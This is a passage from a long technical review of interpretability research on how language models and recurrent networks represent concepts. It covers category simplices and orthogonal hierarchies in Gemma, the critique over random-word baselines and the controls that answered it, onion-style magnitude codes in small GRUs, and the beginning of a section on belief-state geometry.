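The group defines the representation of a category with several values as the convex hull of the values' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For mammal, bird and fish, this is a triangle. Adding reptile normally makes it a tetrahedron.

By this definition, any list of concepts has a polytope, including the paper's example of "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The group proves the stronger claim that *k* values form a simplex, with *k* corners in *k* − 1 dimensions, if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no move along that line could make "fish" more likely without changing the ratio of the probabilities of "mammal" and "bird". In a triangle, the model can do this by moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side.

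Theorem 8 covers hierarchies. It lists four kinds of right angle:

- "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal"
- "animal" and the contrast between "mammal" and "bird"
- the contrast between "plant" and "animal" and the contrast between "mammal" and "bird"
- the step from "animal" to "mammal" and the step from "mammal" to "dog"

All four results follow from the requirement that adding a broad concept must not change the relative probabilities of the narrower concepts within it. The step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector separates mammals from other animals. If the "animal" vector pointed even slightly along that step, adding it would make mammals more likely relative to other animals.

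As a small example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and the contrast between "mammal" and "bird" is (0, −1, 1). Both are at right angles to "animal". "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both include the "animal" vector. The theory therefore predicts right angles between the steps but a clear similarity between siblings.

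Unlike the weekday circle, this geometry is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, and Park and colleagues present it as an extension. The vector for "bird" is the animal vector plus one further vector, which is the kind of sparse sum the hypothesis describes. A simplex needs several dimensions, but it is reducible under the definition by Engels and colleagues because, like a one-hot code for weekdays, it splits into separate yes-or-no features.

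### Testing on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets under broader ones. For each set, Park and colleagues collected the words in it and in all the sets below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

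To estimate a set's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction along which the members of a class lie close together and far from everything else. Here the direction is

Cov(g_w)⁺ E(g_w), rescaled to length 1

where E(g_w) is the average of the whitened vectors in the set and Cov(g_w)⁺ is a pseudo-inverse of their covariance, which reduces the weight of directions in which the words differ from each other. The length of the final vector is the words' average position along this direction. The plain average of the words gives a similar but noisier estimate.

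The group first checked whether such vectors exist. They fitted each one on 70% of the set's words and tested it on the remaining 30%. Theorem 4 predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, the group shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that every word kept its place in WordNet but received another word's vector. The held-out members then scored close to 0. A vector fitted on some animals can therefore be used to identify other animals, and this depends on what Gemma has learned.

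They next added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories to the activation and measured how the logits shifted between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the shift over all pairs for three examples.

| Contrast added | Shift within that contrast | Narrower contrast | Shift within the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
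| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while on average the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change. Individual words vary a good deal around these averages, though, and a shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, changes the odds between two words by a factor of about three. The shifts are the same for every prompt because they depend only on dot products between the added vector and the unembedding vectors, so the test is closer to a second measurement of the vocabulary than to an intervention on a running model. The group fitted these vectors on all the words and reported no shuffled control for the table, so the fitting itself may explain some of the small shifts in the last column.

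The theory's two main predictions also held. Cosine similarities between the vectors followed the WordNet hierarchy, with high values for siblings and for parents and children. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference vector (the child's vector minus the parent's) was close to 0. The group found the same for verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, but did not test verbs in the latter.

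### The same shapes from random words

The objection came from interpretability researchers who ran the paper's code on categories with no hierarchy. They used ChatGPT to produce five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. The plots showed the same right angles and simplices as those for animals. The real animal categories also produced these shapes when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one.

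Simplices arise easily by chance, since three random points on a sheet of paper form a triangle and four random points in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron. A plot in which four categories occupy four corners is therefore no evidence that a model organises them that way. Another researcher repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were nearer the centre than those for animals, so the size of a simplex may still carry some information.

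The critics attributed the right angles to whitening, which pushes the vocabulary towards having all its tokens at right angles. They illustrated this with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions, where they argued that whitening makes all six vectors exactly perpendicular. We can now invent a hierarchy in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* a "nant" and *c* a "blip".

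The critics gave "blegg" the vector *a* + *b* + *c*, which is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "lant" the vector *a*. With these lengths, one of the four right angles fails, because the dot product of "blegg" with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is −2. With the length that Theorem 4 requires, "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). The step to "lant" is then (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The contrast between "lant" and "nant", (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), is also at right angles to "blegg" and to the contrast between bleggs and rubes. This arbitrary hierarchy therefore satisfies the theorem.

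Gemma has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. The critics argued that the result should still hold approximately, because random vectors in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

They also tested emotions. In their plot, joy and sadness appeared to be at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. If whitening hides the opposition, pushing a model away from sadness would not push it towards joy.

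### Controls for set inclusion

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied to an early version of the objection that relied mainly on plots. The critics added the six-token example and the untrained matrix in a longer version. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper includes the shuffled controls described above and several others.

Park pointed out that the critics had plotted the emotion words in a plane defined by "sadness" and "all emotions" without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, sadness and joy had a cosine of 0.22. This is about ten times the typical value for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and it is positive, as the theory predicts for two siblings under "emotion". The cosine between sadness and the contrast between sadness and joy was 0.68, so these two vectors were not perpendicular, contrary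 to the critics' caption. This corrects the plot but leaves the concern about steering, since steering away from sadness would also steer slightly away from joy. Park and coauthors argued that sadness and joy need not be opposed, because some contexts make both sad and joyful words more likely. The critics called the new controls much better but were still concerned about steering.

To test whether high dimensions alone explain the right angles in hierarchies, the revised paper replaces each parent with a randomly chosen feature. The cosine between the random parent and the step to the child is then far from 0. This is expected, because random vectors in high dimensions should be nearly orthogonal, and the step between two orthogonal vectors is not orthogonal to either of them. For example, the step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with (1, 0).

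The six-token example depends on random vectors and also on the tokens for "lant" being a subset of the tokens for "blegg". Park and colleagues concede that this subset relation is enough to produce right angles. With shuffled vectors, parents were still at right angles to the steps to their children, as long as the fit used all the words.

Their appendix shows why. Suppose a parent has 100 words, a child has 40 of them, and the words' vectors are perpendicular, each with squared length *d*. If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the parent's dot product with itself is d/100. Its dot product with the child comes from the 40 words they share, and is 40 × d/(100 × 40), also d/100. The step from parent to child therefore has a dot product of zero with the parent, so the two are at right angles whatever the words mean.

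The group then broke the inclusion by fitting each vector on a separate random 70% of its words. In the example, the parent's average now uses 70 words and the child's 28, and they share only about 20. The parent's dot product with itself rises to d/70, but its dot product with the child stays at d/100, so the cosine between the parent and the step becomes −0.21. The group measured cosines of about −0.2 for shuffled vectors, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed close to 0.

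Real categories pass the test because their words have something in common. The average of 70 animal words is nearly the same whichever 70 the researchers pick, so it doesn't matter which words the two samples share. The test also requires mammal words to lie, on average, as far along the animal vector as all animal words do, which is roughly what Theorem 4 predicts. The test could have failed if, for example, Gemma represented mammals as far more typical animals than insects.

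These controls answer the substance of the longer version of the objection, because shuffled vectors are as meaningless as random ones and they fail once the words are split. No similar control supports the polytope plots or the right angles measured on complete word sets. The evidence that holds up is that Gemma's vectors for a category can be used to identify unseen members, that siblings resemble each other, and that the right angles persist after the split. The shuffled control also supports the sibling result, because shuffling removed the resemblance between siblings but not the one between parents and children.

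### Category structure after 2024

Passing the split test doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applied the same estimation method to vectors derived only from how often words occur together. The parent vectors were again at right angles to the steps from parent to child, though the angles varied more than in Gemma.

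*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) also shows how much a comparison with random data can change a result. It examined how clearly representations fall into groups in 14 language models. Groups found by a clustering algorithm were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups of the same words, but random points with the same covariance as the representations came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of that separation. The remaining difference is a lower bound on what the models learned, because the random points inherit directions of variation that the categories themselves created. Untrained versions of the models had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones.

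A network can also arrive at a simplex by discarding the relations between categories. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), networks learned a small artificial language in which each input had a colour and a shape, and each output label stood for one combination, such as a red circle. The labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Early in training, the networks nevertheless arranged their representations by colour and shape, in some cases almost perfectly. Later, the representations moved steadily towards a regular simplex, in which every label is equally far from every other. The largest networks were best at forming both arrangements, so limited capacity does not explain the early one. In a perfectly regular simplex, sibling categories are no more alike than unrelated ones. This is another reason why the similarity between siblings in Gemma is more informative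 than the simplices.

### Hierarchies in earlier layers

Whitening the unembedding vectors only makes sense at the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers open. Their method also needs single-token concepts, so it can't handle "Babe Ruth is a baseball player".

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same geometry throughout a network. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine between the child's and parent's vectors was 0.72, and the step between them was at right angles to the parent's vector, which implies that the child's vector is about 1.4 times as long as the parent's. However, set inclusion alone produces such right angles wherever the parent's vector is an average that includes the child's words, so this result is weaker support than the split test in Gemma.

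*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method for the middle layers and applies it to four Llama and Qwen models. Using prompts such as "Osaka is part of", the method fits a linear map from the model's representation of the child, Osaka, to its representation of the parent, Japan, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains. Inverting a map gives a vector for each parent that points towards its typical children.

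They tested these vectors on branches not used for fitting. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They included only relations that the model could already identify in a multiple-choice question. To identify a parent, they picked the vector with the largest dot product with the child's activation. To intervene on "Paris", for example, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from its activation at every layer and added the vector for "part of Germany". The intervention succeeded if Germany became the more probable answer. The table compares their maps with an ordinary linear classifier in Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included some of the test examples.

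| Domain | Parent identified: maps | Parent identified: classifier | Intervention succeeded: maps | Intervention succeeded: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

The interventions could change Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but not LeBron James's from basketball to tennis. Because each level has its own map, answers at different levels can contradict each other. For example, the method placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and classified dolphins as both cetaceans and fish.

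Reading a hierarchy from the activations was easier than changing it. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the parents of 80% of organisms on a shared test set, but only 12% of interventions succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that drive this model's predictions may not be linear. A map fitted on people could often identify the parents of other kinds of entity, but interventions across domains succeeded much less often, and almost never between some pairs of domains.

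The maps performed best when the researchers limited them to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. This is compatible with the polytope account, since a simplex with 200 corners would need 199 dimensions. But it does not test that account, because Sakata and colleagues did not measure whether levels are at right angles. They compared the overall shapes of the hierarchies using a method that does not require matching individual points. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text collections. The hierarchies of locations and organisms therefore have similar shapes, although they occupy different subspaces.

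In the middle layers, a concept's vector also changes with context, so a single vector for "bird" is at best an average over contexts. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the activations of about 1,000 words moved between a neutral prompt and prompts about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The main direction of movement explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones.

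### Languages within families

Languages also form a hierarchy outside WordNet. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of translated words, such as an English word and its French equivalent, to get a direction. They then compared these directions using the causal inner product.

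Most pairs of directions that had no language in common were nearly at right angles. Marinov's group acknowledges that whitening in high dimensions can produce this by itself, so they examined the exceptions. The exceptions matched known relationships between languages, which would not happen by chance.

The evidence for polytopes is weaker. In plots of each family, the four languages formed something like a tetrahedron, approximately at right angles to the direction for the family. Marinov and colleagues did not compare these plots with shuffled vectors. Any four vectors would normally form a tetrahedron, and the right angle could arise because the words for a family include the words for its languages. The distances between the corners are more informative, because closely related languages lay nearer to each other.

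Adding a language direction to the final activation shifted the logits towards words in that language, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. Some of the overlap between directions may come from spelling rather than meaning. Directions involving German overlapped with directions for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

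## Sequences stored by magnitude in small recurrent networks

Weekday circles, number helices, character-count curves and category simplices occupy fixed subspaces that linear tools can read and overwrite. At the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, Csordás and colleagues presented a code that has no such subspace. When a small recurrent network memorises a sequence, it encodes each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

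### One state for the whole sequence

A recurrent network stores all its information about earlier tokens in its state, a single list of numbers that it updates with each token. A transformer can instead use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network from 2014. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate state u from the new token and the old state, then mixes the two:

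h_new = (1 − z) · h_old + z · u

The update gate z is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each channel (coordinate) of the state. A channel keeps its old value if its gate is 0 and takes the candidate value if its gate is 1. A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. According to the textbook page *Gated Recurrent Units (GRU)*, gates can help a network skip HTML code when classifying the sentiment of a web page, or reset its state when a new chapter of a book begins.

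Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences. The network reads one to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, then a start marker, and must output the same symbols in the same order. It can't memorise the answers, because there are about 20 trillion sequences of nine symbols. While it answers, it receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input (autoregressive feedback). The group trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million sequences. On 5,000 new sequences, the 48-channel networks were exactly right 95% of the time, the 64-channel networks 97%, and the larger ones almost always. The group studied how the state holds the sequence once the network has read the last symbol.

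### A subspace for each position

The linear representation hypothesis suggests that the state has one subspace for the first symbol, another for the second, and so on. The group tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023), which looks for a rotation of the activation space after which separate groups of coordinates hold separate variables. A rotation can reveal structure that isn't visible in individual neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No set of neurons lined up with the steps of the expected algorithm, but rotating one layer revealed them.

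Suppose we want the network to output "b d a c". We run it on a base sequence that is wrong in the first and third places, "x d y c", and on a source sequence that is right only in those places, "b p a q". We rotate both final states with a matrix R, copy the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the source to the base, and rotate back:

h′ = Rᵀ (A ⊙ R h_source + (1 − A) ⊙ R h_base)

Here A is 1 for the coordinates to copy and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the network has a subspace for each position, the edited state should produce "b d a c". The researchers froze the GRU and trained R and the assignment of coordinates to positions to make such edits succeed. The method could leave some coordinates unassigned, since the network might also store other information, such as the length of the sequence.

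The table gives the share of edits that produced the predicted sequence, for this hypothesis and the two that followed.

| Assumed code | 48 channels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

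The networks of the two largest sizes have a subspace for each position. According to the paper's introduction, the networks with 128 channels do too, but their score was 0.01.

### Pairs of neighbours

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. For "b d a c", these are (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). A network with feedback can use such pairs to produce the sequence. After it outputs "d" and receives it back as input, it can find the pair that begins with "d" and output the other member, "a". This is not enough for "b d b a", where two pairs begin with "b". The networks also solved sequences with repeated symbols, so they must also use some other mechanism.

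Changing one symbol changes two pairs, so the researchers edited one position at a time and copied both affected pairs. The edits succeeded 97% of the time at 256 channels, about half the time at 128, and almost never at 48 or 64. The perfect scores at the largest sizes are not evidence that the networks store pairs, because copying two pairs also copies everything that copying a single position would. The smallest networks repeated nearly all sequences correctly, and neither hypothesis explained how.

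### Reading the largest symbol first

The researchers got their clue from the update gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates of different channels closed abruptly at different points in the sequence, and each channel kept the value it held when its gate closed. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together.

To see what this does, suppose that every gate is 1 for the first symbol, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and that the candidate state is simply a fixed vector for the current symbol. The state then develops as follows:

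h₁ = u₁

h₂ = 0.9 u₁ + 0.1 u₂

h₃ = 0.99 h₂ + 0.01 u₃ ≈ 0.89 u₁ + 0.10 u₂ + 0.01 u₃

Each symbol is about a tenth as large as the one before. For a simple example, take the scales as exactly 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and use four symbols in a state with two channels: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1). The sequence "b a b" becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The network can recover the sequence by repeatedly reading the largest symbol and subtracting it:

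1. The dot products of (0.1, 1.01) with a, b, c and d are 0.1, 1.01, −0.1 and −1.01. The largest belongs to b, so the first symbol is b.
2. Subtracting 1 × (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01). The best match is now a.
3. Subtracting 0.1 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01). The best match is b again.

Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, since each step peels off a layer. The GRU can do the subtraction because the symbol it has just produced is fed back to it as input. Two channels are enough here for 12 combinations of symbol and position, because the vector for b has the same direction in first and third place and differs only in length.

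The group also built a toy network that can use only this method. Each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. After the start marker, the sign of the scale flips, so adding a symbol back to the state removes it. Because the factor is below 0.5, all later symbols combined are smaller than the current one (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... stays below 0.67 of its size). All five toy networks the group trained repeated every test sequence correctly.

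### Testing the magnitude code

To change the symbol in position j of a real GRU, the researchers subtracted a vector for the old symbol and added one for the new symbol, both scaled for that position:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = g γʲ + β j + b

They trained the 30 symbol vectors E and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b, and kept the GRU frozen. The term γʲ shrinks the scale by a constant factor with each position. In the example above, changing "b a b" to "b c b" means adding 0.1 × ((−1, 0) − (1, 0)) = (−0.2, 0). The state becomes (−0.1, 1.01), which decodes as "b c b".

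These edits worked 83% of the time at 48 channels and 87% at 64, where the subspace edits had failed almost completely. Fixing both γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced accuracy to 21%.

The example also shows why copying a subspace fails. Suppose we want to replace the second symbol of "b a b" with the second symbol of "a c b", whose state is (0.9, 0.01). Since a and c differ only in the first coordinate, we copy that coordinate and get (0.9, 1.01). This decodes as "b a a" instead of "b c b", because the copied coordinate came mostly from the first symbol of "a c b". Choosing another direction doesn't help, because any direction that distinguishes a from c in second place distinguishes them ten times as strongly in first place, where the same vectors enter at ten times the size.

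### How this differs from a circle

The weekday circle contradicts only the claim that each feature has one dimension, because its plane always represents the weekday. But the onion code uses the same directions for every position in the sequence. Under the linear hypothesis, 0.1 × a would mean that a is weakly present, but here it means that a comes second. Csordás and colleagues therefore present their result as a counterexample to the claim that features are directions.

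The stored state is still a sum. If we treat "a in first place", "a in second place" and "a in third place" as separate features with the vectors a, 0.1a and 0.01a, every state is a sparse sum of such vectors. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where an activation is a sum of this kind, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can read each feature from the activation. The onion code formally meets the first condition but not the second, because a linear probe that gives 1 for "a in second place" must give 10 for "a in first place", when it should give 0.

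### Decoding with and without feedback

If the network stores symbols in layers, a probe should fail to read all positions at once. The group trained several probes on the final states of networks with 64 channels. For comparison, it trained GRUs that received only a blank token while answering, so they could not remove each symbol from the state after outputting it.

| Probe | Networks trained with feedback | Networks trained without feedback |
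|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The networks trained with feedback keep the whole sequence in their states, but a decoder has to recover it step by step. The onion probe does this from the final state alone. It picks the best match with a small network, subtracts that symbol at its learned scale and repeats, so it supplies its own feedback. The information is available to any decoder that can alternate between reading and subtracting, which a linear probe cannot do. This suggests a weaker conclusion than the group's, which was that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code at all.

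In 64-channel networks trained without feedback, the edits to pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so distributed alignment search can find subspaces in small networks that have them. Small state size alone therefore does not explain why the method failed at 64 channels in the tests of the first two hypotheses.

### Success on networks with a linear code

The magnitude edits also succeeded 94% of the time on networks with 1,024 channels, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that all the networks begin with open gates and close them in order, so a smoothly shrinking scale can approximate the large networks' sharper pattern.

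This is possible because the intervention's s_j contains a separate scale for every channel. If one channel shrinks slowly and another quickly, a symbol's vector changes direction from one position to the next. With hundreds of channels, the edit can then imitate separate subspaces. A single scale for the whole state is therefore a simplification of what the researchers tested.

Among networks trained without feedback, the same edits reached 0.98 at 1,024 channels, although linear probes decoded those networks perfectly. A high score for the magnitude edits therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has an onion code. Neither does high accuracy for the onion probe, which decoded 96% of sequences from networks without feedback at 64 channels. The case for an onion code in the small networks depends on the other results. Both kinds of subspace edit failed, as did the linear and MLP probes,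 the gates closed gradually, and the magnitude edits scored much higher on the networks with feedback (0.87 at 64 channels) than on those without (0.41).

A more general objection is that non-linear interventions can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps reached perfect scores even on language models with random weights. The magnitude intervention is far less flexible. It has 30 symbol vectors and four vectors of scaling parameters, whereas even the rotation matrix for a state with 64 channels has 64 rows. It also fails on small networks without feedback, so it does not fit every network.

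### Why small networks use it

The group attributes the onion code to a lack of room in the small networks. A network that used one direction for each combination of symbol and position would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions (300 in the paper). With an onion code, it needs only 30 directions at different scales.

A small state encourages a network to use the onion code but does not force it to. At 64 channels, the networks without feedback solved the task perfectly, and linear probes could read most of their states. The onion code had a clearer advantage at 48 channels, where the networks without feedback did poorly on the task while those with feedback still got 95% of sequences right. The evidence thus suggests that the onion code arises from a small state combined with a task in which the network receives its own outputs as input.

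The code suits that task unusually well. It can return a sequence in order or in reverse, but a network has to remove the four largest symbols before it can read the fifth. A language model needs to retrieve a name or a fact from the middle of a text without going through everything before it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't provide such general storage.

Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy model, the ninth symbol has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. The group also tried bf16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.004, so adding 0.0007 to a value near 1 would change nothing. Even so, bf16 caused the GRUs no problems, perhaps because many channels hold copies of the same information. The group did not determine how many symbols the code can store.

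### Later work on recurrent networks

Other recurrent networks use magnitude differently. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to produce as many response tokens as they had seen example tokens, from 1 to 20. The networks kept one count that rose during the examples and fell during the response. Earlier studies of similar tasks found signs that the magnitude of the representation grows with the count. This is compatible with a linear code, in which a larger value along a direction means a larger count.

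Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, studied networks that must reproduce each input after a fixed delay. Their inputs are numbers, mostly zero, and the network never receives its own output. When the update is linear, an input's vector shrinks and also rotates with every step. For a made-up example with a delay of three steps, suppose that each step turns the vector by 90 degrees and shortens it to 0.8 of its length:

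| Age of input | Vector |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | (1, 0) |
| 1 step | (0, 0.80) |
| 2 steps | (−0.64, 0) |
| 3 steps | (0, −0.51) |

A readout along (0, −1) that sets negative results to zero responds to an input that is three steps old and ignores newer ones. The total turn of 270 degrees is close to what Sharma's group found when inputs were rare. If the inputs from one and three steps ago are both active, the readout computes 0.51 − 0.80 and outputs zero, so the scheme fails when inputs are frequent. In an onion code, the vectors shrink without turning, and feedback separates the layers. Sharma and colleagues assume linear features from the start, so their theory covers the case without feedback and is not a test for an onion code.

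Neuroscience-inspired studies have also found that memory in recurrent networks can have a non-linear geometry. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), networks kept items in memory on a curved torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and changed the geometry of the torus when they retrieved the items. This curvature is different from storing an item's position in the sequence as the length of a vector.

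### State-space models and transformers

Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models, which are recurrent networks that compete with transformers and update their state mostly linearly. One of these, Mamba, has a gate much like the GRU's. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, and a low value preserves the state. Mamba could in principle store an onion by lowering this gate as a sequence goes on. However, it computes the gate only from the block's current input, whereas a GRU also uses its state. The first block would therefore have little information about its position in the sequence, though later blocks might get that information from earlier ones.

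*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence on Mamba decays exponentially with distance. This decay gives each position its own scale, with the newest token largest, as an onion code requires. An onion code also requires each token to keep the same direction at every distance, which a decay curve does not show. The recall circuit in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) works by direction. It stores each token with the preceding token as its key, and retrieves the stored token when a matching key appears. It can therefore access any item in any order, which an onion code can't do.

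Transformers have less need for an onion code, because attention lets them look back at the original tokens. Grant and colleagues found that small transformers recomputed the count from the whole input at each step instead of carrying a running total. Transformers also rescale their activations through layer normalisation, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes may favour features stored as directions over those stored as magnitudes. The same paper describes the onion result as covering small language models, but the 2024 experiments used only GRUs. The normalisation argument is weaker for the onion code, because rescaling a whole vector leaves the ratio between its layers unchanged. The onion probe itself uses layer normalisation, which the 2024 researchers found greatly sped up its training.

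*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes in the direction of a transformer's representation vectors with equally large changes in their length. Changing direction mainly affected which tokens attend to which, while changing length affected how intensely later layers process a token. Neither effect involves storing several items on one line.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might develop similar codes, because they track a very large number of features in relatively few dimensions. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the GRU study, knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable in a non-linear code. A 2026 table by Lee and colleagues lists an onion representation only for GRUs. Neither finding is strong evidence that large models lack such codes, because most studies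 search with linear tools, which also fail to find the code in the small GRUs. Even the recurrent-network study *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) considered three ways of storing a series of objects, all of them in subspaces.

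## Probability estimates as positions on a surface

A network that predicts an uncertain sequence has to represent how likely each possible explanation of the sequence is. Unlike the symbols stored by the small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, these probabilities never appear in the input. Since 2024, researchers have found transformers that represent such estimates as positions in a triangle or on a curved surface. Linear probes can usually read the position, but no single direction can represent it.

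### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. We can name each state after the token it emits most often. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it has reached then emits the token it is named after with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

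To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each state given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table that gives, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and emitting the token x. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

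Before any token, the observer's belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and after an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the observer first accounts for a possible change of state, which gives state A a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.773 and the other two 0.114 each. Multiplying these by each state's probability of emitting B gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing by their total gives the new belief, (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

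| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The three probabilities sum to 1, so two of them determine the third, but one doesn't determine the other two. State A has probability 0.075 after a single B and also after a single C, but the observer should expect another B in the first case and another C in the second. A belief is therefore a point in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state. The simplices for categories such as mammal and bird also have a corner for each alternative, but beliefs mostly fall between the corners.

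### Why the reachable beliefs form a fractal

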